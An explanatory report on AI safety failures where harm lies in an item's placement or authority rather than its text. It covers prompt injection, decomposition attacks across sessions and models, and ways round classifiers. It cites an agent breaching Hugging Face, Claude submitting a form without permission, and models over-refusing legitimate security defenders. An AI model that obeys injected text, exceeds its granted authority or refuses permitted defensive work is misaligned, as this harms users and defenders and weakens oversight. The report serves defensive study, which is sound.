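# AI safety failures in which harm lies in an item's role or placement, not its content

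## What it means for harm to lie in role or placement

AI developers rely heavily on safeguards such as content classifiers, which are models that label an item safe or unsafe based on its own text. The item may be a request, a passage in a document, a program's output, an action or a training example. Some failures get past these classifiers largely regardless of how good the classifiers are, because the item's text is harmless and the harm comes from where the item is placed or what it does there.

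Whether an AI assistant should act on the sentence "forward the quarterly figures to the outside auditor" depends on where the sentence appears and how it got there. If a finance manager types it to an assistant with access to the company's mail and files, the assistant should find the figures and send them. If the manager asked only for a summary of the morning's email and the sentence is in one of the messages, the assistant should mention the request but send nothing. If the sentence is in the file where the assistant keeps notes between sessions, the right response depends on its origin, since the manager may have set up a quarterly routine, or the assistant may have copied the line from a stranger's email a month ago. A company that trains models may also put the sentence into a training set, paired with a response that complies. Nobody forwards anything at that point, and whether the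 example does damage depends on what habit it reinforces together with thousands of others.

### How a model receives text

A large language model processes its input as one sequence of tokens, units about the size of a word or part of a word. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this sequence as containing the system's instructions, the user's questions, the earlier conversation, retrieved web pages and the model's own reasoning. Developers mark each stretch of the sequence with a role, a label that identifies the speaker as system, user, assistant or tool. Some companies add other roles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for instance, gives the customer who builds an application a "developer" role, separate from that of the person who uses it.

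A tool is a program that the model can call, for example to fetch a web page or send an email. The model writes a message addressed to the tool, the application runs the program and adds the result to the stream under the tool role, and the model continues from there. An agent is a model that repeats this loop to pursue a goal. Some of its calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to undo.

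Roles also differ in authority. OpenAI trains its models to trust instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool. The *Model Spec* is stricter and gives instructions inside tool results and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers a case almost identical to that of the auditor's figures. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, the model should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them. So two large developers agree on how the assistant should treat the manager's inbox. But if the manager had delegated authority to the email by writing "deal with whatever the auditor's email asks for", the same line would have become an instruction to act on, even though its role label would have stayed the same.

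These rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the document. Nothing in the stream prevents a model from acting on a line in a tool result. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, getting a model to obey text supplied as data as if it were an instruction. Ye and colleagues trace the weakness to role confusion, a model's tendency to treat text as coming from the role it sounds like rather than the role it is labelled with.

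### Content harm and relational harm

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, distinguish content harm from action harm. Content harm depends only on the output. It includes toxic text, defamation, leaked secrets, instructions for wrongdoing and disinformation, which is equally harmful whoever asked for it. Action harm depends on whether the user permitted what the action does. In their example, an agent with a tool for deleting accounts retrieves content that includes a request, presented as a product test, to remove a particular user's account. The deletion command contains nothing objectionable, and it would be correct if an administrator had asked to close that account.

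A compact notation for this comes from Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*. Let T be the text of a request, I the intent behind it, and C the context of its use, including who is authorised to do what and to which target. The label H, harmful or harmless, is then

H = h(T, I, C).

Schwarz presents this as a conceptual relation and does not try to estimate h. Content harm is the special case in which h has the same value for every I and C. In the auditor example, T stays fixed while H varies, so a classifier given only T must misclassify at least one placement.

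Li and Zhao distinguish text from actions more sharply than the cases allow, because the acceptability of text can depend on context even when no action is attached. Analysts responding to a break-in and criminals preparing one may ask about the same malicious program in much the same words, as Schwarz points out, but they should get opposite answers. An agent's input also usually contains the user's request and role labels, so it includes some of the relevant context, though Li and Zhao hold that granted authority is absent from what the model receives. Their claim does hold for the action's own text, which doesn't include the authority behind the action, so a safeguard that inspects only that text lacks this information.

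Disguised text falls outside the category. A classifier may miss a harmful request that has been encoded or rewritten in euphemisms, but once decoded, the request is harmful wherever it appears and whoever wrote it. The harm is in the text itself, so a better classifier could find it. Attacks can combine harmful content with harmful placement, as when a line planted in a web page is in the wrong place and also asks for something nobody should do. A content classifier has a fair chance of catching the harmful request but cannot detect that the line is in the wrong place.

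### Four facts the text can leave out

In these failures, the relevant context is mostly four facts: which other items this one will be combined with, who wrote it, what the user or owner authorised, and what else is in the dataset.

Even the manager's own order can cause a leak when combined with another item. Suppose an earlier message that morning led the assistant to change the auditor's address in the contact list. The manager then types the order in good faith, and the assistant sends the figures to a stranger. Both the address change and the order are routine, so a reviewer who sees only one of them has no reason to stop it. In a decomposition attack, someone deliberately exploits this weakness of reviewing items separately by dividing a harmful task into requests that are each permissible and then combining the answers.

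Authorship is the fact people use most readily. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a request to transfer funds is routine from a manager and potentially catastrophic from a stranger. For an AI system, the equivalent knowledge is provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what it passed through. A role label is a poor substitute because it identifies only the last step. An email arrives as tool output whether the auditor or an impostor wrote it. A note in a memory file may have lost even that label, and memory files are part of an agent's standing context, the files and descriptions it routinely loads and treats as guidance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, observe that researchers who study attribution call a retrieved passage evidence, those who study retrieval call the same passage context, and those who study security call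 it a taint source. The names reflect different connections between the passage and everything around it.

An AI assistant can exceed its authority, the set of actions that a user or owner has permitted, even when no attacker is involved. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed cases in which Claude, the company's model, had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Submitting a form is an ordinary action, and the fault lay in the missing permission. Anthropic withheld the details to protect the organisations involved and described the real-world impact as minimal, so the cases show little about the scale of the problem. The manager's sentence also grants limited authority. It permits one transfer of certain figures to one auditor, and an assistant that attached the whole finance folder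 would have exceeded it. This is why security engineers favour least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the permissions its task needs.

The composition of the dataset matters only for training, where all the items together shift the model's later behaviour. One example of an assistant forwarding figures on request is unremarkable. But if a large share of the dataset shows assistants sending out documents without checking who asked, a model may learn carelessness that no single example displays. A reviewer who checks the examples one at a time could therefore approve them all.

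A monitor is a second system that watches an AI system's traffic or actions and can flag or block them. It may have access to some of these facts that a content classifier lacks, if someone has recorded them and passes them on.

### Two older versions of the problem

Computer security researchers knew about both missing permissions and dangerous combinations decades before language models. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own permissions. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, would write debugging output to any file the user named. It also collected statistics on its own use, and the staff gave it permission to write in its home directory so that it could save them. The company's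 billing records were in that directory too. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy rejected three obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to its home directory, but somebody with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to revise it whenever a new sensitive file appeared. All three are content checks applied to a file name. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, and no way to specify which one it was relying on for a given write. Hardy preferred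 to use capabilities, references that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it, so that users could give the compiler only the access they held themselves.

An assistant that reads a stranger's email while holding the manager's permissions is in much the same position as Tymshare's compiler. The parallel is limited, because the compiler did what a user asked, using a permission that came from somebody else, and never mistook data for an instruction.

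The aggregation problem arises when a collection needs more protection than any of the facts in it. In *NCSC Technical Report 005* (US National Computer Security Center, 1996), Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues give the traditional example of an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which every entry is unclassified but the book as a whole is secret. They also describe a case from network management, where news of one failed circuit is of little use to an adversary, but a list of every current failure may expose a single point whose loss would bring the network down. The problem can arise with only two facts, since an employee's name and a salary figure may both be open while the link between them is sensitive.

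Database designers could handle the name and the salary by labelling the link between them. Ashby and colleagues found no effective mechanism for the telephone book, and they reported that some researchers thought such policies fundamentally unsound. Part of the difficulty was setting a threshold. They describe a list of Army units, each of them unclassified, and say it was hard to get anyone to state how many units a person could compile before the list became secret. Agencies kept these policies anyway, because treating every circuit report as sensitive would have made the work impractical. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, proposed instead to name the specific secrets in a database and control how much of each the system discloses.

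The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows US officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that meets the ordinary standard for classification and that the individual items do not reveal.

### How researchers measure detection

A classifier or monitor usually produces a score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which the system flags or blocks an item. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that do. Lowering the threshold never lowers either rate, so a safeguard can catch every attack by blocking everything. Even a 1% false-positive rate would block 10,000 requests a day at a service that handles a million harmless ones. The AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a detector ranks cases,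 independent of any threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Studies of attacks often report the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal.

A high AUC on one set of requests may be a poor guide to the AUC on another. Schwarz trained probes, small classifiers that work from a language model's internal activity, on five models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on assorted subjects for each. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of a further 100 harmful requests. On a broad test set, the AUC was between 0.996 and 0.999. Schwarz then applied the same probes and thresholds to 70 pairs of requests, written by language models and checked by hand, each pairing a harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar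 form. The AUC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones.

The probes were better at ranking requests within a pair, scoring the harmful request above its partner in roughly 83% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model. That did not yield a usable threshold, because a harmless request on one topic could outscore a harmful request on another. Other types of classifier trained on the same broad data blocked fewer legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. The original probes rarely blocked anything on XSTest, a set of 250 challenging but harmless prompts, so a developer who checked only that set would have missed the overblocking.

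Schwarz's pairs are still an easier case than the auditor's sentence, because the two requests in a pair ask for different things in different words. When Schwarz trained probes directly on matched pairs, the probes recovered the distinction in all three models tested. A matched benign request is an ordinary user's request for the same help that an attacker needs. It removes the remaining difference in the text, so probes trained this way have nothing to learn from.

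## What a classifier cannot decide from content alone

Suppose 100 people send an AI service the same request, word for word, and one of them means to do harm with the answer. A classifier that reads only the request can't tell the 100 apart. If it allows them all, it makes one mistake, and if it blocks them all, it makes 99. Blocking half of them at random doesn't help, since that would make 50 mistakes on average.

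More generally, if a text is harmful in a share p of its uses and a classifier blocks it with probability q, the expected error rate on that text is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p,

which can never be lower than the smaller of p and 1 − p. Statisticians call the average of this minimum over all texts the Bayes error. Better training can bring a classifier closer to the Bayes error but cannot lower it. Only more information can do that, by dividing the uses of a text into groups with different values of p. If the service knew which of the 100 senders had a record of fraud, for instance, it could treat them differently.

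The minimum error rate in this example is only 1%, but the classifier that achieves it lets the attacker through every time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing an attack is c times as bad as refusing an ordinary user, blocking is the better choice only when p, the share of these requests that come from attackers, is greater than 1/(1 + c). With one attacker in 100, c would have to exceed 99. A developer might well set it that high for biological weapons, but would be unlikely to for help with a spreadsheet macro. Attackers can also take advantage of this threshold by making requests that many ordinary people make, since those have a low p.

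The calculation allows only two verdicts, but a model can also give a partial answer. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) notes that although identical text cannot reveal a user's intent, a model may still offer a limited explanation that omits the details that would enable harm. This works only when ordinary users and attackers need different information. With a matched benign request, they need the same information by definition, so the model cannot withhold it from the attacker without also withholding it from the ordinary user.

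Partial answers are also hard to get right. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts, each containing a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. Unsafe answers scored 0, and safe ones scored between 0 and 1 for helpfulness. On the ambiguous prompts, the models averaged 0.48 and lost more points through unsafe answers than through excessive caution. General answers were not reliably safe, since on a risky topic they can still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. Models did better when they turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that.

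### Rare harm and false alarms

Even when harmful and harmless texts differ, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong if harmful items are rare. Suppose one item in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful items with a false-positive rate of 1%. In ten million items, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,050 would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

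This problem arises because harm is rare, so even a monitor with far more context than a classifier would have it. That is a good reason to send flagged items to a second, more careful check instead of refusing them outright.

### Early proofs and their assumptions

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) made an early theoretical case against relying on content filters. It defines censorship as any method a provider uses to restrict a model's inputs or outputs to a permitted set. Its three arguments depend on quite different assumptions.

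A computer program's behaviour may not be apparent from its text. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program might carry out a long calculation and do something forbidden only if the calculation ends. A filter could judge this program only by working out whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do so in every case. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but they cite the long struggle to detect viruses as a sign that the problem is hard in practice. The theorem also does not rule out a filter that is right about nearly all the programs people actually write.

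The second argument by Glukhov and colleagues does cover outputs of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes, such as encryption, and that an encoded harmful text is as harmful as the original if the recipient can decode it. For any permitted output and any forbidden one, some transformation turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. A filter with no information about which transformations the user knows therefore cannot rule out that a harmless-looking output encodes a harmful one. They conclude that such a filter must permit everything or nothing.

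That conclusion follows only if a text should be forbidden whenever it could have a hidden meaning. Very few ordinary paragraphs are encoded weapons instructions, so a filter that passed ordinary paragraphs would rarely be wrong. The proof rules out a guarantee that a filter will never fail, but it doesn't show how often one will.

The third argument is the most relevant to harm that lies in placement. It concerns decomposition attacks, which Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompts. If a user requests the parts of a forbidden text in separate conversations, the filter checks each part without access to the others or to how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fiction, in which several robots each perform an innocent-looking step of a poisoning.

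Mosaic prompts only work if the user knows the structure of the output and what to ask for. A model that supplies letters of the alphabet reveals nothing, because anyone able to arrange them into a forbidden text must already know the text. Glukhov and colleagues therefore think the practical risk has to be assessed case by case.

They also left out two kinds of filter that have since become important. One uses the model's internal activity, and the other judges input and output together. They accept that their second argument would not apply to a joint filter, although the first and third would. They recommend remedies from computer security, including access controls and user monitoring.

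Later proofs address part of this problem. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used standard cryptographic assumptions to construct a model for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The construction hides instructions in a puzzle that takes a fixed amount of computation to solve, more than the filter can perform. They also constructed a case in which a filter fails even though it reads both the prompt and the answer and runs longer than the model. They acknowledge that the models in these proofs behave in contrived ways. The results show that no method of filtering works for every possible model, but they don't give an error rate for any real one. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) proved that limiting how much harmful information a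 model leaks over many answers must also make it less useful to benign users.

### How much better training can recover

Some mistakes that look like a limit of content have a more ordinary cause. The probes that Schwarz trained on assorted requests did much worse on 70 matched pairs than on a broad test, and they blocked most of the legitimate requests in those pairs. The 70 pairs were the primary set in a collection of 450. Results were similar on the other three sets, where the AUC was 0.165 to 0.344 lower than on the broad test and the probes blocked 47% to 100% of the legitimate requests. A better threshold was not enough to fix this. When Schwarz chose thresholds on some of the 70 pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 23% to 33%.

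Either the requests did not contain the information needed to separate them, or the probes had learned the wrong thing. To find out which, Schwarz trained new classifiers on the matched pairs. In all three models tested, the AUC on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995, and the average error fell to between 4% and 11%. Classifiers trained on the 70 pairs also worked on two of the other sets, with an AUC of 0.930 to 0.982. The requests therefore did contain the information needed to separate them. In the original training data, dangerous topics and harmful requests went together so closely that a probe could do well by recognising the topic.

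Even crude classifiers showed the same pattern. Two that used only the frequencies of words or short strings of characters scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test but 0.535 and 0.567 on the 70 pairs, little better than guessing. After training on matched pairs, both reached about 0.95. Schwarz also got better results without training on the exact test material, by fitting probes and setting their thresholds on a separate collection of about 4,000 reviewed requests. On the 70 pairs, these probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones. That is much better than the original probes, but still a lot of refusals.

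So part of the failure lay in the training data, which developers can improve, though how large a part is less certain. Language models wrote the pairs, one person labelled them, and an automated judge found that the two requests had a similar form in only 72% of cases. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from quirks of wording that real traffic would not share. Schwarz also labelled each request by what it asks for, regardless of who is asking, and better training data cannot help a classifier distinguish between two people who ask for the same thing in the same words.

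### When defenders and attackers ask for the same thing

Security work produces many such requests because defenders often study attackers' tools. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. The company's investigators tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The investigators instead ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on the company's own machines to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI (2026) later announced that the intruders were its own models, which it had been evaluating.

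Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, describes the underlying problem as a role-information limitation. A filter that evaluates only a piece of malicious code cannot account for the requester's role. Siddik adds that responders and attackers may make different requests in practice. For example, a request to identify which machines a program has infected is more likely to come from a responder. The limitation applies fully only when both would make the same request, and a single incident cannot show how often that happens.

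In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of how refusals hurt defenders. They collected 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt was legitimate, but the three models they examined refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and watered-down answers as refusals. The rate was 30.5% for prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. The models refused most often where defenders most needed help, at 43.8% for securing systems against attack and 34.3% for analysing malicious software.

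The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which users said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. The difference might have arisen because people mention authorisation when the task is sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused prompts to remove the statement. The refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the statement itself was part of the cause. The researchers suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers who make them falsely.

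That suspicion is partly justified, because anyone can type a claim of authorisation, and if models accepted it, attackers would include it too. But a model that holds the claim against the user penalises honest people for giving relevant information. Siddik argues that evidence of a responder's role should come from an independent issuer, expire after a set time, be revocable and leave a record for auditors. Even then, an attacker could steal the credential. This kind of verification happens outside the text, so a classifier could use the result only if the provider passed it on.

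The three models in the competition study date from 2024, and newer ones seem less prone to refuse clearly legitimate requests. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 150 real questions from a security forum. The models complied with nearly all the benign questions. On 50 ambiguous ones, where the purpose or the user's permission was unclear, they complied 75.3% of the time.

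Yang and colleagues then preceded each ambiguous question with a fabricated conversation in which the assistant had already answered or refused it. The models complied in 57.8% of cases after a fabricated refusal and 81.0% after a fabricated answer, although nothing about the user's purpose or permission had changed. In another test, the conversation went through the task in stages before the user asked for a further version. Compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2% across 75 questions of all kinds, and from 199 to 180 of 200 responses on the benign ones. More text does not necessarily provide more information about the relevant facts, and it can make a model less helpful to people with ordinary purposes.

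### Harmful text in a harmless task

Content can also mislead in the other direction, when a user supplies harmful material for an ordinary task. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to perform nine everyday tasks, such as translating, summarising or polishing, on 1,357 passages that broke OpenAI's usage policies. Translation led to a harmful response in 51% of cases. The models varied widely. Across the nine tasks, Qwen3 gave about four harmful responses for a typical passage, while Llama 3 averaged fewer than one for every five passages.

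Chu and colleagues regard this as a failure of alignment. They compare the models with professional translators, whose code of ethics requires them to refuse material that could harm the public. But their measure depends mostly on an automated moderation model that evaluates the text of the response, so an accurate translation of a harmful passage may count as harmful whoever requested it. A moderator deciding whether to remove a post in a language they can't read needs such a translation. Under Schwarz's labelling rules, however, moderation and analysis count as legitimate work.

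The same request could thus get opposite labels in the two studies, even if it was understood correctly in both, because they differ on whether its purpose should count. For some material the purpose hardly matters, since a translated weapons manual gives new readers access to the instructions even if the person who requested it had no bad intentions. It matters more when a hateful post is translated for a moderator, whose purpose is to limit the post's reach.

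One way to keep these cases apart is to give each conversation two labels. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) proposes separate labels for intent, meaning an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and for content, meaning harmful material in the conversation. Harmful content without harmful intent then becomes its own category, which includes material that reaches a benign user through a retrieved document or a tool. A provider could block harmful content in a consumer chatbot and, in a business product, record repeated attempts to obtain it even if the model refused them all. But whoever assigns the intent label still has to infer intent from the conversation.

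### Reading the answer together with the request

Classifiers can judge a message in context, but the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. These classifiers are models trained on artificial examples, which Anthropic generates from written rules about what its assistant may and may not help with. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways around the first version. In "reconstruction attacks", attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a long, otherwise harmless input and had the model put them together. In other attacks, the model's answer used innocent words for dangerous things, so the output looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the input. Both methods tended to make the model less capable. Two attacks lowered Claude Opus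 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32% and 49%.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the whole conversation. It first assesses the user's prompt, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. Scattered pieces often become recognisable in the answer, because the model has to reassemble them to respond. Code words are also easier to interpret, because the classifier has the input that defines them. In terms of the minimum-error argument, the exchange classifier reads a longer text, so many uses that look identical in the answer alone no longer do.

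Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter first stage that screens everything and passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the protected model's internal activity, which adds almost no compute because it reuses computation the model has already done. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first stage because that stage does not refuse anything itself.

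To test robustness, Anthropic paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. The field was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious vulnerability was an attack that drew answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems:

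| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

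Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system requires roughly 1% more computing. In a test that took an estimated 1,700 hours, nobody found a method that got all eight questions answered at half the normal detail. A refusal rate of 0.05% also greatly reduces the base-rate problem. If one item in 100,000 is harmful and the detection rate is again assumed to be 95%, about one flag in 54 would be right, instead of one in 1,050.

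The systems' drawbacks are easier to compare than their robustness. With only one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be several times higher, and the gap between the first and last systems might be chance. The systems also protected different models, and the payments and test questions changed between rounds. Specialists working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic cites an 87% reduction in refusals from the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers. Most of that reduction came before the exchange classifier, since the separate classifiers in this comparison already refused only 0.073%.

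The choice of field also favours a content classifier, because detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whatever the user's intent or authority. The same method would work less well on malicious software, which both incident responders and criminals have reason to study. Even on weapons, the probe flagged benign scientific questions more often than the larger classifiers did.

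### What one conversation leaves out

An exchange classifier could not have distinguished Hugging Face's investigators from an intruder. Their conversation would have contained real attack commands and a request to explain them, and an intruder trying to understand a stolen tool could have produced the same conversation. The classifier would have lacked the information that the investigators worked for the company under attack. A monitor has the same problem when it examines an agent's action without information about what the owner authorised.

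An exchange classifier also checks only one conversation at a time. If a user requests the pieces of a harmful task in one conversation, the task may become recognisable when the model combines them. But a user can request the pieces in several conversations and combine the answers elsewhere, so that the model never writes the harmful whole. Each exchange can then be harmless throughout, and even a perfect exchange classifier would be right to pass it.

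Some providers already consider more than the content of a single exchange. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that some requests in these fields go through a further automated check, and that a notice of such a check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken the rules. An earlier version of the page said these notices could depend on recent account activity as well as on the request. An account's history can connect conversations that an exchange classifier would judge separately, unless the user spreads them over accounts that the provider cannot link.

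## Harmful tasks divided into harmless requests

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harmless analogy for a decomposition attack. Someone who wants to build a robot asks a chatbot about battery chemistry in one conversation, motor torque in another and sensor calibration in a third. The questions have little in common and none mentions a robot, but the answers all serve one project. Even if the provider had banned help with robots, a content classifier would have no reason to flag any of the three conversations.

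To state this formally, let h be the harmful task, q₁, …, qₖ the requests, and xᵢ the model's answer to qᵢ. The attacker combines the answers by some procedure C, which may be another model or the attacker's own work. The requests are a decomposition attack on h if

C(x₁, …, xₖ) achieves h, but no single pair (qᵢ, xᵢ) does,

and if each pair is permissible on its own. The definition allows two or three of the answers together to be nearly as dangerous as the whole set. It also says nothing about whether the attacker needed the model's help.

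Some requests in an attack may match benign ones. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a scheme that OpenAI reported, in which people applied for jobs under false identities and used language models at each step of recruitment, including for writing cover letters, which honest applicants also want.

Liao and colleagues also express the danger as a probability. Let R be the chance that the combined answers fall within a set of forbidden results, and R* the same chance if the answers came from the distribution that the model learned to imitate in training. If Δ is the model's average excess loss, a measure of how far its answers depart from that distribution, then

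|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

As models improve, Δ shrinks and R approaches the level of risk that the training data supports. That level could be zero, so the theorem doesn't show that larger models are more dangerous. The bound is also too loose to predict anything about long answers. Five answers of 500 tokens each, with an excess loss of 0.01 per token, give a bound of about 3.5, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

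### Safe models that are unsafe in combination

Developers usually test models for misuse one at a time, but attackers can combine several. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, point out that many harmful tasks can be split into a difficult but harmless part and an easy, malicious one. An attacker can give the difficult part to a frontier model (one of the most capable available), even if that model refuses harmful requests, and the malicious part to a weaker model without such safeguards.

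In the robot example, the weak model would design a forbidden robot for anyone who asked but get the engineering wrong. The frontier model could do the engineering but would refuse to design the robot, so both would pass a safety test. But once the frontier model has explained the batteries, motors and sensors, the weak model only has to combine the explanations.

Jones and colleagues tested this with 300 tasks that called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the frontier model, never succeeded alone because it almost always refused. Llama 2 70B usually complied but succeeded only 2.0% of the time. When Opus did the ordinary programming and Llama did the malicious part, the success rate was 42.7%. When Llama did both parts itself, the rate was 3.3%, so most of the gain came from combining the models rather than from splitting the task.

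This was the largest gain in the experiment. Mistral 7B already succeeded 24.3% of the time alone, and using it with Opus raised that to 49.7%. Mixtral 8x7B's rate rose only from 25.3% to 31.3%. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw, so the exact rates depend on its judgement.

In that experiment, the researchers chose how to divide the work. In another, the weak model divided it. It proposed three harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the frontier model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples when attempting the harmful task. On 130 tasks involving malicious scripts, the weak model Mixtral succeeded 10.8% of the time alone and 21.5% with help from the frontier model Opus.

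Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned frontier model could enable harm without producing a harmful output. A developer therefore cannot establish that its model is safe to release by testing that model alone, because the risk depends on which other models attackers can use. The test results can also go out of date, since any later release from another company creates new combinations of models.

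Liao and colleagues tested how much the result of such an attack depends on the model that answers the harmless-looking questions. For each of 600 harmful goals, a 14-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed wrote five neutral-looking questions and later combined the answers. Only the model answering the questions changed. In both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, a panel of four language models tended to rate the combined answers as more useful to an attacker when a larger model had answered.

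Partial refusals offered little protection. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19.2% of the questions, more than any other model tested, but fully refused only 1.8%. Its answers remained among the more useful. DeepSeek-Chat fully refused 11.1%, and its answers were less useful. A cautious partial answer may be a good response to one ambiguous question and still contain a fragment that an attacker can combine with others.

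### Testing with questions that are both refused and hard

Brown and colleagues argue that most existing sets of misuse questions cannot measure what an attacker gains by dividing a task. If a guarded model answers a question when asked directly, the attacker has no reason to divide it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading set. And if a weak, unguarded model can answer alone, the attacker doesn't need the guarded model at all. Brown and colleagues therefore define uplift as

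uplift = success rate of the attack − success rate of the weak model alone.

Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses is a test with 50 questions in biology and a smaller set in cybersecurity. A language model wrote thousands of multiple-choice candidates, and the test includes only those that Claude refused, that several strong models answered the same way, and that weak models got wrong in at least four of five attempts. Only about 1% of the candidates passed.

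Dividing the biology questions into parts helped most against GPT-5, the model with the strictest refusals. Asked directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all the questions and scored 1.3%. Brown and colleagues then had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, divide each question, send the parts to GPT-5 and work out an answer from the replies. This scored 45.3%, or 50.6% after they trained the small model to divide harmless questions better. The best conventional jailbreak scored 18.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.7% without any attack, up to 88.7% with jailbreaks and 82.0% with division.

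The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the uplift. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so GPT-5's direct score was far below what guessing would achieve. When Qwen2.5-7B did all the work itself, it scored between 28% and 33%. By the researchers' definition, the uplift was therefore about 17 to 23 percentage points. With only 50 questions, a different selection could easily shift the score by several points.

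The parts were also not as harmless as the definition requires, since GPT-5 still refused many of them and answered only 48.3%. Brown and colleagues checked that the gain came from avoiding refusals. Dividing questions that a strong model would answer anyway lowered accuracy, which suggests that division does not improve the model's reasoning.

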